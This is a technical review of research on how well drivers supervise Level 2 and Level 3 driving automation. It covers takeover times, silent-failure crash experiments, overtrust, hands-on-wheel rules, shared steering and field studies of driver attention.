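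Nasser's explanation for their late reactions is that drivers monitor less when they are relieved of control and their trust grows. But a driver might also see the pedestrian immediately and wait for the car to brake, in which case the problem is overtrust rather than lack of awareness. Eye tracking could distinguish the two, because a driver who looks late was not watching, while one who looks early and acts late was probably waiting. The difference matters to designers because an attention reminder might help the first driver but would not help the second.

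Anyone repeating the experiment should also record speed. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react will travel 25 metres in that time at 60 km/h and 21 metres at 50 km/h. If people slow down near hazards when driving manually, as careful drivers do, they will cover less distance before reacting and so seem to react sooner, even when they take just as long.

The main evidence against overconfidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who found that drivers' ratings of themselves broadly matched how quickly they took over. Their 57 drivers, aged 18 to 81, used conditional automation (Level 3) in a simulator at 100 km/h while doing a memory task of varying difficulty. Seven seconds before the car would have reached two crashed vehicles, it gave three beeps and a message to take over. Each driver took over nine times, in different combinations of traffic and memory task, and rated after each takeover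 how demanding it had been and how capable they had felt.

In the 497 usable takeovers, drivers who rated their own capability higher generally acted sooner after the request. When Liang and colleagues grouped the takeovers by the two ratings, the groups' average takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 6.6 seconds after the request. They concluded that drivers can correctly perceive both the task's demands and their own capability.

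That conclusion goes further than the data. Heavier traffic and harder memory tasks lowered drivers' ratings, and may well have slowed their takeovers too. The match could therefore come from drivers knowing which situations are difficult, which is useful, without knowing how fast they are. A driver could rank all nine takeovers correctly and still believe she was a second faster in each than she was. Liang and colleagues could not have detected this error because they pooled the takeovers instead of comparing each driver's forecasts with her responses.

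Drivers rated themselves when they already knew how the takeover had gone, which also made it easier for them to rate themselves accurately. One capability statement was "I responded to the takeover request promptly", and one demand statement was that the time left to take over was short. A driver who responds slowly has less time left, so slow takeovers would tend to get higher demand ratings even if drivers had no insight into their own ability.

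The same data contain hints of overconfidence. Among drivers who rated themselves most capable, takeover time tended to rise with rated demand, though unevenly, and Liang and colleagues suggest that people who feel very capable may put off taking control. In their abstract, they report considerably longer takeovers when drivers felt highly capable and thought the task was easy, which is the pattern expected from overconfidence. But in the results section, they report the notable increase among drivers who felt least capable and found the task most demanding. Because these accounts conflict, it would be unwise to cite the study for either until someone has checked the data.

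| Study | Setting | What drivers judged | Measured response | Did the judgements match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macquarie University, described by Downes | Simulator, automated and manual | Situation awareness | Distance travelled before reacting | No, ratings were higher where reactions were later |
| Liang and colleagues | Simulator, Level 3 with a takeover request | Task demand and own capability | Time from the request to the first action | Broadly, across pooled takeovers |
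| Horrey and colleagues | Test track, manual with a phone task | Own performance on each task | Braking response time, stopping errors, timing at the clocks | Mostly not |
| Lesch and Hancock | Test track, manual with a memory task | Confidence in dealing with distraction | Stopping performance | Not among women |

All four studies measured how people responded, but none asked them to predict their response time in seconds. They asked about awareness, capability, performance or confidence instead, and only Lesch and Hancock are known to have asked beforehand. Two of the four studies involved automation, and one of those used a signal to show drivers when to act. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that drivers reliably know how ready they are, but not to estimate the typical gap between perceived and actual readiness at Level 2. An engineer who needs that figure for a safety case would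 need to measure it.

### What surveys of owners add

Surveys reach many more drivers than simulators do, and those drivers have used their own cars for months or years. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, released a survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli of drivers who used partial automation. The owners thought tasks other than driving were safer with the system on. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% were comfortable treating the car as self-driving, compared with 42% of users of Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

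Drivers who are comfortable treating a Level 2 car as self-driving are mainly showing overtrust in the car, because their comfort implies that it can manage alone. Drivers who think it is safer to use a phone with the system on could be showing either overtrust or overconfidence in their own ability. Researchers could tell the two apart with a follow-up question about what would happen if the car did not brake for a stopped vehicle while the driver was reading a message.

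The differences between makes suggest that human nature alone does not explain drivers' beliefs. The cars' behaviour, the names and advertising of the systems, and the kinds of people who buy each make could all contribute. Results for one make may therefore not apply to another, which matters to anyone buying company cars. The make with the most relaxed owners may not have the least ready ones, because its system may handle more situations or monitor drivers more closely. The survey did not test how owners respond.

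How long people have had the car also matters. As drivers in the AAA Foundation's research gained experience, they became more comfortable with not monitoring the automation closely and reported doing more things unrelated to driving. A manufacturer that tests only new owners could therefore measure the gap between drivers' forecasts and their responses at its smallest. Comparing new and long-standing owners of the same model would show whether forecasts become more optimistic with experience, responses become slower, or both.

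Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, used online videos to test whether people could anticipate failures. They collected 277 clips that drivers had posted of minor failures, such as swerving within the lane or braking sharply for an obstacle that the system had not recognised. They asked more than 400 people how risky the situations looked and how they would respond. Two-thirds did not recognise the risky situations before things went wrong. Xiang and colleagues describe the cars as Level 3, but they selected clips in which "the automated system drives and the driver only monitors", which is the driver's role at Level 2.

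The viewers were watching a screen, so the result concerns judgement rather than reaction speed. The collection also had no clips of normal driving for comparison, so a viewer who called every clip dangerous would get a perfect score, and it is impossible to tell whether the others missed real warning signs or had none to see. If even an attentive viewer sees no warning signs, telling drivers to pay more attention will not help with that failure.

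### Keeping the test realistic

The biggest threat to a test of readiness is that people invited to a driving laboratory may guess that an emergency is coming. A driver waiting for one is not in the state the test is meant to examine. Liang and colleagues had to discard 15 of their 513 takeovers (just 3%) because drivers had taken control before the request, but others may have been waiting for the signal with their hands near the wheel. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which drivers who did not expect an accident intervened late or failed to avoid a crash, while those who knew a hazard was likely paid less attention to secondary tasks.

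Repeating the event makes this worse. Liang and colleagues varied the order of the scenarios between drivers, which prevents practice from favouring one scenario over another, but the ninth takeover is still not a surprise. Only the response to the first event is much use for judging readiness for a rare failure. An assessor can still use later responses to see how quickly drivers improve, but should not average them with the first.

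Asking drivers for a forecast can make them more alert, even a week in advance. To check, the assessor can give a randomly chosen third of them the questionnaire only after the drive. If this group responds more slowly than the rest, the questions have made the others more alert, and the measured gap is too small. The late answers can't serve as forecasts, because drivers will adjust them to fit what has just happened, but comparing them with the early ones shows how much a single bad experience changes drivers' opinion of themselves.

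A simulator also removes the danger, which could distort the result in either direction. Drivers who know they cannot be hurt may relax and respond late, or they may concentrate harder because someone is watching them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may have affected their drivers' responses. The manual group helps because any effect that is the same in both groups cancels out when the assessor subtracts one gap from the other. But if the lack of danger makes people more willing to look away when the car is steering, the effect will not cancel out, and only a test in a real car can rule that out.

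Using a real car on a closed track, with a soft target in place of the stopped vehicle, restores some of the sense of danger, but drivers are harder to surprise because they can see that there is no ordinary traffic. A practical compromise is to run the full test in a simulator and then repeat it with a smaller group on a track. If the gap is similar in both, the simulator is probably adequate for comparing later versions of the design. If the gap is much larger on the track, the assessor should use the track figure when deciding how much time drivers need.

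## Measuring what drivers do when the rare event comes

Most experiments on how drivers take over from automation measure only takeover time, usually from the moment the car asks the driver to take over. A Level 2 car may fail without asking. A few researchers have staged such silent failures on test tracks and in simulators, and their results look much worse for Level 2 than the usual takeover times. On a Swedish test track, more than a quarter of drivers hit an obstacle even though almost all of them were looking at the road ahead.

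### From noticing to stable control

Responding to a hazard takes six steps: noticing it, realizing that the car will not deal with it, deciding what to do, getting hands and feet to the controls, steering or braking, and regaining stable control. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) describe a similar sequence that ends with the first steering or braking. The steps can overlap, since a driver may grab the wheel before working out what is wrong. Each common measure covers only part of the process.

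| Step | Common measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Time until the eyes reach the road, or until a visible surprise reaction | Whether the driver understands what they see |
| Understanding | Questions during a pause in the simulator, or an interview afterwards | The moment at which the driver understood |
| Deciding | Delay between the surprise reaction and the first action | How much of the delay was spent moving hands and feet |
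| Hands and feet to the controls | Time until a hand touches the wheel or a foot reaches a pedal | Whether the driver then does anything |
| Steering or braking | Takeover time, which ends at the first steering or braking action | Whether the action is the right one and strong enough |
| Regaining stable control | Shortest time to collision, hardest acceleration, lane position | Where the driver is looking |

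Researchers cannot directly observe a driver understanding or deciding, so they infer both from the steps before and after. An assessor should therefore record several steps rather than only the last. From takeover time alone, an assessor cannot distinguish a driver who looked late from one who looked early and waited for the car.

A driver who takes over quickly may still be slow to avoid the hazard. In *Coming back into the loop*, Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017) put 75 drivers in a moving simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h). For some of them, a grey fog hid part or all of the road for 100 seconds at a time. When the fog lifted, a flashing symbol prompted drivers to check the road and decide whether to take over. In two of the six events, the car ahead braked hard three seconds later.

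Drivers who had seen the road throughout switched off the automation an average of 3.7 seconds after the alert, compared with 4.5 seconds for those who had seen only thick fog. But all the groups began really trying to avoid the car ahead at about the same time, between 4.7 and 5.1 seconds after the alert. Many drivers had touched the brake or wheel earlier without doing anything useful. Starting to avoid the car too late predicted a crash, but a long takeover time did not.

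Louw and colleagues measured how late drivers responded by dividing the closing speed by the gap between the cars. At a closing speed of 9 metres a second and a gap of 30 metres, the result is 0.3 per second, which means the cars would collide in 3.3 seconds if the closing speed stayed the same. Every driver who crashed began to respond after this figure had passed about 0.3 and only braked. Some drivers who responded just as late avoided a crash by steering. The time left when the driver starts a committed manoeuvre is therefore more useful to an assessor than the time since the alert.

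All the collisions happened in the first of the two critical events, even though half the cases came from the second. This supports using only the first event to judge drivers' readiness for a rare failure.

Drivers' control of the car may also remain unsteady after they take over. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, a thesis based on test-track and public-road experiments, Pipkorn (2022) found that drivers looked at the road ahead less than in manual driving for up to 15 seconds after a takeover request. They were already steering by then, so a researcher who measured only takeover time would count them as ready.

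### How long drivers take to take over

The largest collection of takeover times is the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which combines 129 studies of Level 2 or higher automation, almost all in simulators. They measured from the takeover request or the critical event, whichever the study used, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies yielded 520 average times for different groups and conditions. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports that these averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

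Much of that range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. The longest average time came from a study in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so drivers had no reason to hurry. At the other extreme, drivers in another study took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. Neither task resembles responding to a stopped vehicle that comes into view on a motorway.

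The range also understates how much individuals differ, because each of the 520 figures is a group average. In *Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025) describe the range as covering "520 takeovers", which would make 19.79 seconds the slowest driver's time, when it is the slowest group average. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, slides for a summer school, Martens and Zhang (2020), who both worked on the meta-analysis, warn that individuals could have taken much longer than these averages. They add that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, so the drivers who matter most for safety barely affect the mean.

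Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Holding a device or doing a visual secondary task slowed them down. They were quicker after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request or no request. Age had no consistent effect, which is a reason not to treat slow responses as a problem of older drivers.

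The most quoted evidence on how drivers differ comes from Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017). According to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they tested 26 people aged 20 to 52 at a simulated 70 mph, with and without a secondary task. Drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control after a request. Takeover times were longer and varied more with a secondary task.

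Nothing dangerous was happening in that experiment, so 25.7 seconds is how long a driver may take when they see no need to hurry. They could probably have acted much sooner in an emergency. The figure is still a useful warning for anyone designing a Level 3 car that hands back control at a motorway exit, but it would be wrong to use it as the response time to an obstacle.

Drivers seem to use much of the time they are given. Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies, whose results Zhang and colleagues summarise. The mean takeover time after the request was 1.14 seconds with a time budget of 3 seconds, 2.05 with a budget of 4, 2.69 with 6 and 3.04 with 7. A long takeover time alone therefore does not show whether the driver was unable to act sooner or chose not to. An engineer also cannot work out how much time would be left under a short budget by subtracting a takeover time measured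 under a generous one.

Drivers need time after their first action as well as before it, according to the review that gave the 2.72-second mean. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* divides the time budget into the takeover time and a buffer in which the driver completes the manoeuvre. Across the studies where both could be calculated, takeover took about 2.65 seconds on average and the recommended budget left a further 6 seconds. Designers of Level 3 cars can try to provide that buffer by issuing the takeover request earlier, though drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. When a Level 2 car fails without warning, the driver has only as much time as the view of the road allows.

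### Why an average is the wrong design figure

Most takeover times fall at the short end of the range, but a minority of drivers take far longer, which the mean alone doesn't show. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was typically about 12% higher. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiplied the median by 1.123 to estimate the mean when a study reported only the median.

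Suppose that drivers first touch the controls an average of 2.7 seconds after a takeover request, with a standard deviation of half that, and that these times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. These numbers are invented but plausible. On these assumptions, the mean is about 12% above the median, and 14% of drivers take longer than 4 seconds, 5% longer than 5.3 seconds and 1% longer than 7.2 seconds. If a system gave everyone 2.7 seconds, 41% of drivers would not yet have touched the controls when the time ran out.

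The effect on stopping distance is easy to calculate. A car travelling at speed $v$, whose driver responds after $t$ seconds and then brakes at a steady rate $a$, stops in a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 metres a second) and braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 79 metres to stop once braking begins. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds travels 50 metres before braking and stops in about 129 metres. A driver who responds in 4 seconds travels 133 metres before braking and stops in about 213 metres.

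Suppose the obstacle comes into view 129 metres ahead, which is just enough for the driver who responds in 1.5 seconds to stop. A driver who needs 3 seconds has only 29 metres left when she starts braking and hits the obstacle at about 95 km/h. The table shows what happens at other response times, measured from the moment the obstacle becomes visible.

| Response time | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching an obstacle 129 m away |
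|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 129 m | 0 km/h |
| 1.6 s | 133 m | 25 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 146 m | 55 km/h |
| 3.0 s | 179 m | 95 km/h |
| 4.0 s | 213 m | 120 km/h |

A driver who brakes a tenth of a second too late hits the obstacle at 25 km/h, and the driver who needs 4 seconds reaches it before touching the brake. The impact speed is $\sqrt{2av\,\Delta t}$, where $\Delta t$ is how late the driver is, so it rises most steeply over the first few tenths of a second. This is because a braking car loses little speed in the first metres of a stop and much more in the last few, which the late driver does not have. Designers should therefore not treat a small shortfall in the time budget as a small risk.

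Even these figures are optimistic if the experiment measured response time only up to the first touch of the brake. Louw and colleagues cite several studies of manual driving in which drivers took some time to go from first pressing the pedal to braking fully. To calculate stopping distance, an engineer needs the time until full braking, or an allowance for the difference.

The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports Eriksson and Stanton's advice to design for the range of takeover times, not just the average. To do this, a designer has to choose what share of drivers may be too slow and then test enough people to support that choice. If 59 drivers all respond in time, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of similar drivers would be late. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1% would be late takes 299 drivers,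 all responding in time. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis had only about 20 participants, which is enough to estimate a mean but too few to reveal much about the slowest 1% of drivers.

### What a takeover request hides

Takeover times measured after a request make Level 2 look safer than it is. Drivers who get a request hardly have to notice or understand the problem for themselves, so these times mostly measure how quickly they look up, choose a manoeuvre and move.

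Averages can also leave out drivers who never respond. Louw and colleagues excluded one such case because there was no response to analyse.

Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis also left out studies that required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, although many Level 2 cars require this. Drivers who are already touching the wheel should take hold of it faster, so the published times may overstate how long this step takes in Level 2 cars. The test-track evidence suggests that taking hold of the wheel was not the main problem.

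Pipkorn reports the most direct comparison of drivers with and without a takeover request. A notable number of drivers crashed after supervising a highly reliable system that gave no warning, but none did when a system that needed no supervision issued a takeover request before the same event. The drivers who received the request had switched to manual driving by the time they had to avoid anything, and they had also been told that the car would ask them to take over. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of adding a warning sound to a Level 2 car, because the two systems also divided the work between car and driver differently.

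Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) obtained a similar result in *Automation aftereffects* with 17 Volvo employees, who played a game on a tablet while the car followed another at up to 70 km/h. The car prompted them to take over 9 to 11 seconds before they reached a zone marked out with cones. All of them switched the automation off well before the zone, whether it had been driving for 4.5 or 14 minutes, and nobody crashed. They started steering around the cones at least as early as they had when driving manually. But even if 16% of such drivers would crash, a test with 17 of them would still produce no crashes about one time in 20.

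A buyer or regulator who is given a takeover time as evidence for a Level 2 car should ask what event it was measured from. If it was measured from a takeover request, it applies only to failures that the car can detect and warn the driver about. It would not cover the stationary vehicles that Ford's cruise control was designed to ignore.

### Eyes on the obstacle, waiting for the car

The most important experiments on silent failures took place on the AstaZero test track near Gothenburg. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a car that drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes and then failed to react to an obstacle in its lane. They ran three experiments with 106 drivers in total. For *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later used videos of 76 drivers from the second and third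 experiments to time each step of their response.

The drivers sat in a Volvo XC90 that appeared to steer and control its speed by itself. In fact, a safety driver in the back seat was driving it, a technique researchers call Wizard of Oz. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. Drivers who looked away too long or too often got attention reminders. Thirty of the 76 also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

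The researchers told all 76 drivers about the system's limits, 16 through written instructions and the other 60 through classroom training. They told the drivers to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary, and named objects in the lane as an example of when they would need to act.

After half an hour, the test car came over a crest and the driver could first see the obstacle, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag, about 11 seconds ahead. The lead car soon hid it again. When the test car was about three seconds, or 60 metres, from the obstacle, the lead car swerved out of the lane and revealed it. The test car did not brake or give a warning. At 70 km/h, a driver braking at 7 metres per second squared could have taken about 1.7 seconds to respond and still stopped in time. A driver steering around the obstacle would have had somewhat longer.

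Twenty-one of the 76 drivers crashed. The table, calculated from the counts given by Pipkorn and colleagues, shows how the crashes were distributed.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 76 | 21 | 28% |
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Did not have to | 46 | 12 | 26% |
| Obstacle was a car | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Obstacle was a garbage bag | 46 | 13 | 28% |
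| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 | 46% |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 | 0% |

All but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road for the whole of the last two seconds, so inattention at the critical moment does not explain these crashes. Yet about a third of those who crashed never had a hand on the wheel, nearly half never started to steer, and none braked. In interviews after the drive, 95% of them said they had expected the car to act. Victor and colleagues concluded that engagement depends mainly on understanding the need to act, and that drivers can look at a threat or hold the wheel without understanding this.

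Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before the obstacle. But the typical low-trust driver started steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. By then, the high-trust driver was about 21 metres from the obstacle and the car needed 27 metres to stop, so only steering could prevent a crash. The high-trust drivers had noticed in time, and they probably steered later because they were waiting for the car to act.

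Nearly half of these high-trust drivers crashed, even though they were fast by the usual measure, takeover time. The obstacle was fully in view about 2.5 seconds before impact, so their typical takeover time from that moment was about 1.4 seconds, around half the mean in the meta-analysis. A manufacturer that reported only this time would have made a dangerous design look excellent.

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay by what drivers expect to see. An object grows in the driver's view as the car approaches, and someone who is driving manually brakes when it grows faster than expected. Someone who expects the automation to brake will tolerate more of this growth before concluding that something is wrong. In a simulator study they cite, adaptive cruise control, which normally slows for the car ahead, failed without warning. Its users braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control,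 who knew they had to brake themselves.

That explanation does not account for the 25 high-trust drivers who avoided the obstacle. They tended to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, but the difference was not statistically significant after Pipkorn and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. Of the drivers who crashed, 70% had also looked at the road relatively little during the previous half hour. A plausible explanation is that these drivers had got out of the habit of judging distances themselves, so they took longer to understand what they were seeing even when they looked at the obstacle.

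The strong link between trust and crashing may exaggerate the effect of trust, because drivers rated their trust from 1 to 7 after the event, when they already knew whether they had crashed. A driver who has just hit an obstacle has a good reason to say they trusted the car to avoid it, and one who swerved in time may feel in hindsight that they never trusted it. An assessor who repeats the experiment should ask about trust before the event.

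These crashes are mainly evidence of overtrust. The experiment does not show whether the drivers were also overconfident, because nobody asked them to predict their own response. The two errors may reinforce each other on the road. A driver who believes she could always step in at the last moment feels safe waiting and has less reason to question whether the car will act.

#### Why holding the wheel did not help

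The hands-on-wheel rule had no detectable effect on whether drivers crashed or when they started steering. Drivers under the rule crashed slightly more often and typically started steering 1.3 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers in the same experiment who were free to let go. Both differences could be due to chance. Just before the event, 28 of the 30 drivers under the rule were holding the wheel, so the rule failed because holding the wheel did not make people act.

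The groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. The hands-on rule could have reduced the share of drivers who crashed by as much as 17 percentage points or raised it by as much as 25. Nine people crashed under the rule, so a regulator can conclude that it is not enough by itself, but not that it never prevents a crash.

The result also applies to only one kind of failure. When a car suddenly steers the wrong way, a driver who is holding the wheel may resist by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which more drivers coped with a silent drift out of the lane when they had to put their hands on the wheel after ignoring visual reminders. Holding the wheel may also stop people from using a phone, which this experiment was not set up to test.

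### When the car steers towards a motorcycle

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) examined a silent steering failure in a simulator. Twenty-four people wearing virtual reality headsets overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road. The car held 50 km/h, and the drivers could steer but had no working pedals. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcycle as if it had not detected it, and would have hit the bike if the driver had not intervened.

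Each driver tried two ways of dividing the steering with the automation. In shared control, the driver and the automation both steered all the time, and each could sense the other's force through the wheel. In traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed the wheel hard enough, then stopped steering until the driver let go.

Drivers reacted considerably faster with shared control, measured from when the car began to turn towards the motorcycle. They also kept a longer time to collision and needed less force on the wheel. These results suggest that the hands-on rule in Gothenburg achieved so little because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel without helping to steer. Pipkorn and colleagues had themselves suggested that drivers may need to apply some minimum force to stay involved.

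Part of shared control's advantage may come from how George and colleagues detected a reaction. With shared control, they counted a reaction when the driver's force began to oppose the automation's, and with traded control, when the driver took authority from the automation. A relaxed arm resists a wheel that starts to turn, so some of the quickest reactions with shared control might have been passive. The longer time to collision is better evidence that the drivers were safer, although that difference was statistically less certain.

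After each run, drivers also rated whether they had sufficient control. They tended to feel more in control in runs where they reacted more slowly to the failure, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected.

Complacency is one possible reason, but it does not fit the fact that shared control brought both higher ratings and faster reactions than the other steering mode. George and colleagues suggest instead that drivers who react late have to make a larger correction, which makes them feel more in charge. If so, a narrow escape could strengthen a driver's belief in their own control when it ought to weaken it. The finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because the study tested 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings, which makes a chance result fairly likely.

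The experiment provides little evidence about rare events. The failure occurred in all eight automated runs, each less than two minutes long, and the researchers had warned drivers that the system might cause a collision. The participants were aged 23 to 36 and came mostly from a university. George and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence for an evaluation method, and designers should likewise treat them as a reason to test shared steering on drivers who do not expect it to fail.

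### From the simulator and the track to the road

Simulators may exaggerate some effects of automation. Pipkorn points out that drivers judge whether an obstacle is moving, and how the car is responding, partly from visual detail and physical motion that simulators reproduce badly or not at all. Researchers can also use simulators to stage emergencies that would be too dangerous in real cars, so many published studies involve unusually severe events. In her experiments with real cars, Pipkorn could not confirm the severe delays after automated driving that simulator studies had reported.

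Those experiments also gave drivers different amounts of notice. In the test with the cones, drivers had five to seven seconds after the takeover request before they could see the cones, whereas simulator studies often present the emergency soon after the request. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the realistic setting or the extra time produced the better results. The results are therefore not evidence that a time budget found too short in a simulator would be long enough on the road.

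Takeovers in real traffic appear to be quicker still. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average, with company averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But takeovers that manufacturers report from their own vehicles probably involve trained test drivers whose job is to intervene, so these times are a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary driver would respond.

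The problem with silent failures also occurs outside the simulator. The 21 crashes in Gothenburg happened in a real car, though on an artificial track. The drivers knew they were in an experiment and that two people were sitting behind them, and they may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. Some may have decided that a garbage bag was not worth swerving for, but that cannot be the main explanation, because drivers hit the balloon car about as often as the bag. Some may, however, have recognised that the car was a balloon.

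Other features probably made the drivers more alert than ordinary owners. They had fresh training and frequent reminders, they were under observation, and they had used the system for only 30 minutes. A motorway driver may be travelling at 120 km/h instead of 70, after a year without a problem. This evidence cannot show whether more or less than 28% of drivers would crash in a similar event on the road.

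The experiment also had no manual-driving group, so it does not show how many drivers would have crashed without automation. All 26 low-trust drivers escaped, so the event was at least avoidable. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compares manual driving with Level 2 supervision, though with other hazards. Drivers supervising a Level 2 system began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than manual drivers, with less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard became pressing.

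Comparisons between groups are likely to carry over to the road better than the share of drivers who crash. If one display leads to half as many crashes as another on the same track, with the same obstacle and similar drivers, it will probably be better on the road too. Some trained drivers watch an obstacle and wait, and this is also unlikely to be just an artefact of the track. It requires only a belief that the car will act, which long trouble-free use strengthens.

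Estimating real crashes from such a test also requires knowing how often the event happens. Suppose 100,000 cars each cover 10,000 km a year with the system on, and an obstacle the system will ignore appears suddenly once per million kilometres. That makes 1,000 such events a year. With 76 drivers tested, the true share of drivers who would crash under the track's conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%, or 190 to 390 crashes a year. If the event is ten times rarer, the estimate falls to between 19 and 39. A manufacturer with records of how often its cars meet such obstacles could therefore improve the estimate far more by using those records than by testing another hundred drivers.

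## Tracking attention as drivers get used to the system

The test-track drivers near Gothenburg had used their car for half an hour when it failed, but owners use theirs for years. To study attention over longer periods, researchers film drivers on their normal journeys. Most of these field studies find that drivers do more secondary tasks with partial automation switched on. There is less evidence that drivers do more of these tasks as the weeks pass, and video alone cannot show why a driver looks away.

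### Setting up a field study

A field study needs cameras on the driver's face and hands, the road ahead, and the instrument panel, where icons show when the automation is on. It also needs a record of the car's position and speed.

The hardest part is finding a fair comparison, because drivers mostly use the system on quiet motorways, where they might look away more in any car. The assessor should therefore compare each driver's attention when using the system with that driver's attention when steering manually on the same roads, with the system available but off. Anderson, Glaser and Klauer (2024) matched events in this way in *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*, using criteria such as time of day.

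Matching cannot account for drivers choosing when to switch the system on. Someone may turn it on because they already want to answer a message. The video shows whether the message came before they turned it on. A stronger design is to ask drivers to leave the system off on randomly chosen days.

Coders should record glances and secondary tasks separately, since a driver can drink coffee while watching the road or stare at the navigation screen with both hands on the wheel. They should also separate glances at mirrors from glances at phones and screens, because checking mirrors is part of driving. Hiding the instrument panel from coders keeps them from knowing whether the automation is on, so their expectations cannot bias their coding.

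The length of glances matters as much as their total. In the earlier example of the stopped vehicle, the driver has to start braking within 3.9 seconds of its becoming visible. If she needs one second to reach the brake, her eyes must be back on the road within 2.9 seconds. Suppose she spends a share $f$ of her time looking away, in glances of length $L$, and has $m$ seconds in which to look up. The chance that a hazard appearing at a random moment finds her looking away for too long is

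$$p = f\left(1 - \frac{m}{L}\right) \quad \text{when } L > m$$

and zero when her glances are shorter than $m$. A driver who looks away 20% of the time in two-second glances always looks up soon enough. One who looks away 20% of the time in five-second glances is too late for about 8% of such hazards. An assessor who reported only the 20% would rate the two drivers as equally safe.

The study should begin with a week or two of manual driving and then continue for at least several weeks with the system available, because habits take time to form. The assessor should plot each driver's attention against hours of use rather than weeks, since one driver may use the system for an hour a day and another for ten minutes a fortnight. The assessor should also note every software update, because an update can change the system during the study.

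### Four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist

The most quoted evidence that drivers pay less attention as they get used to the system comes from IIHS and MIT's AgeLab, which lent Volvo S90s to volunteers in the Boston area for four weeks each. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) announced the first results, which Reagan and colleagues published in full in 2021. IIHS later found errors in the video coding and had all the Volvo footage recoded. In the corrected results, the ten Volvo drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as they were at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

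The figure of 17 seems to belong to a different comparison. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), which analysed an updated version of the same ten drivers' data, gives 17 as the ratio between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the last two weeks. With Pilot Assist, the odds of driving with both hands off the wheel rose about 9.6-fold from the first two weeks to the last two. Both figures rest on little driving. In the last two weeks of usable footage, the ten drivers used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total and had both hands off the wheel for less than four minutes of it.

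*Rinse and repeat* added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. Coders checked driving on motorway-type roads at more than 25 mph (40 km/h) for secondary tasks that involve the eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming, and using a phone or the car's controls. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on these tasks. The odds of a task are the share of time with it divided by the share without it. The last column divides the odds with Pilot Assist by the odds in manual driving, so a ratio above 1 means more distraction with the system on.

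| Group | Weeks | Hours of Pilot Assist | Manual | Pilot Assist | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 1.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 0.51 (0.17–1.51) |
| A | 3–4 | 1.0 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.21 (0.84–1.76) |
| B (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 2.4 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.66 (0.26–1.70) |
| B | 3–4 | 0.6 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 3.32 (2.03–5.45) |
| C (9 drivers) | 1–2 | 18.0 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 2.25 (1.10–4.58) |
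| C | 3–4 | 7.9 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 1.34 (0.69–2.59) |

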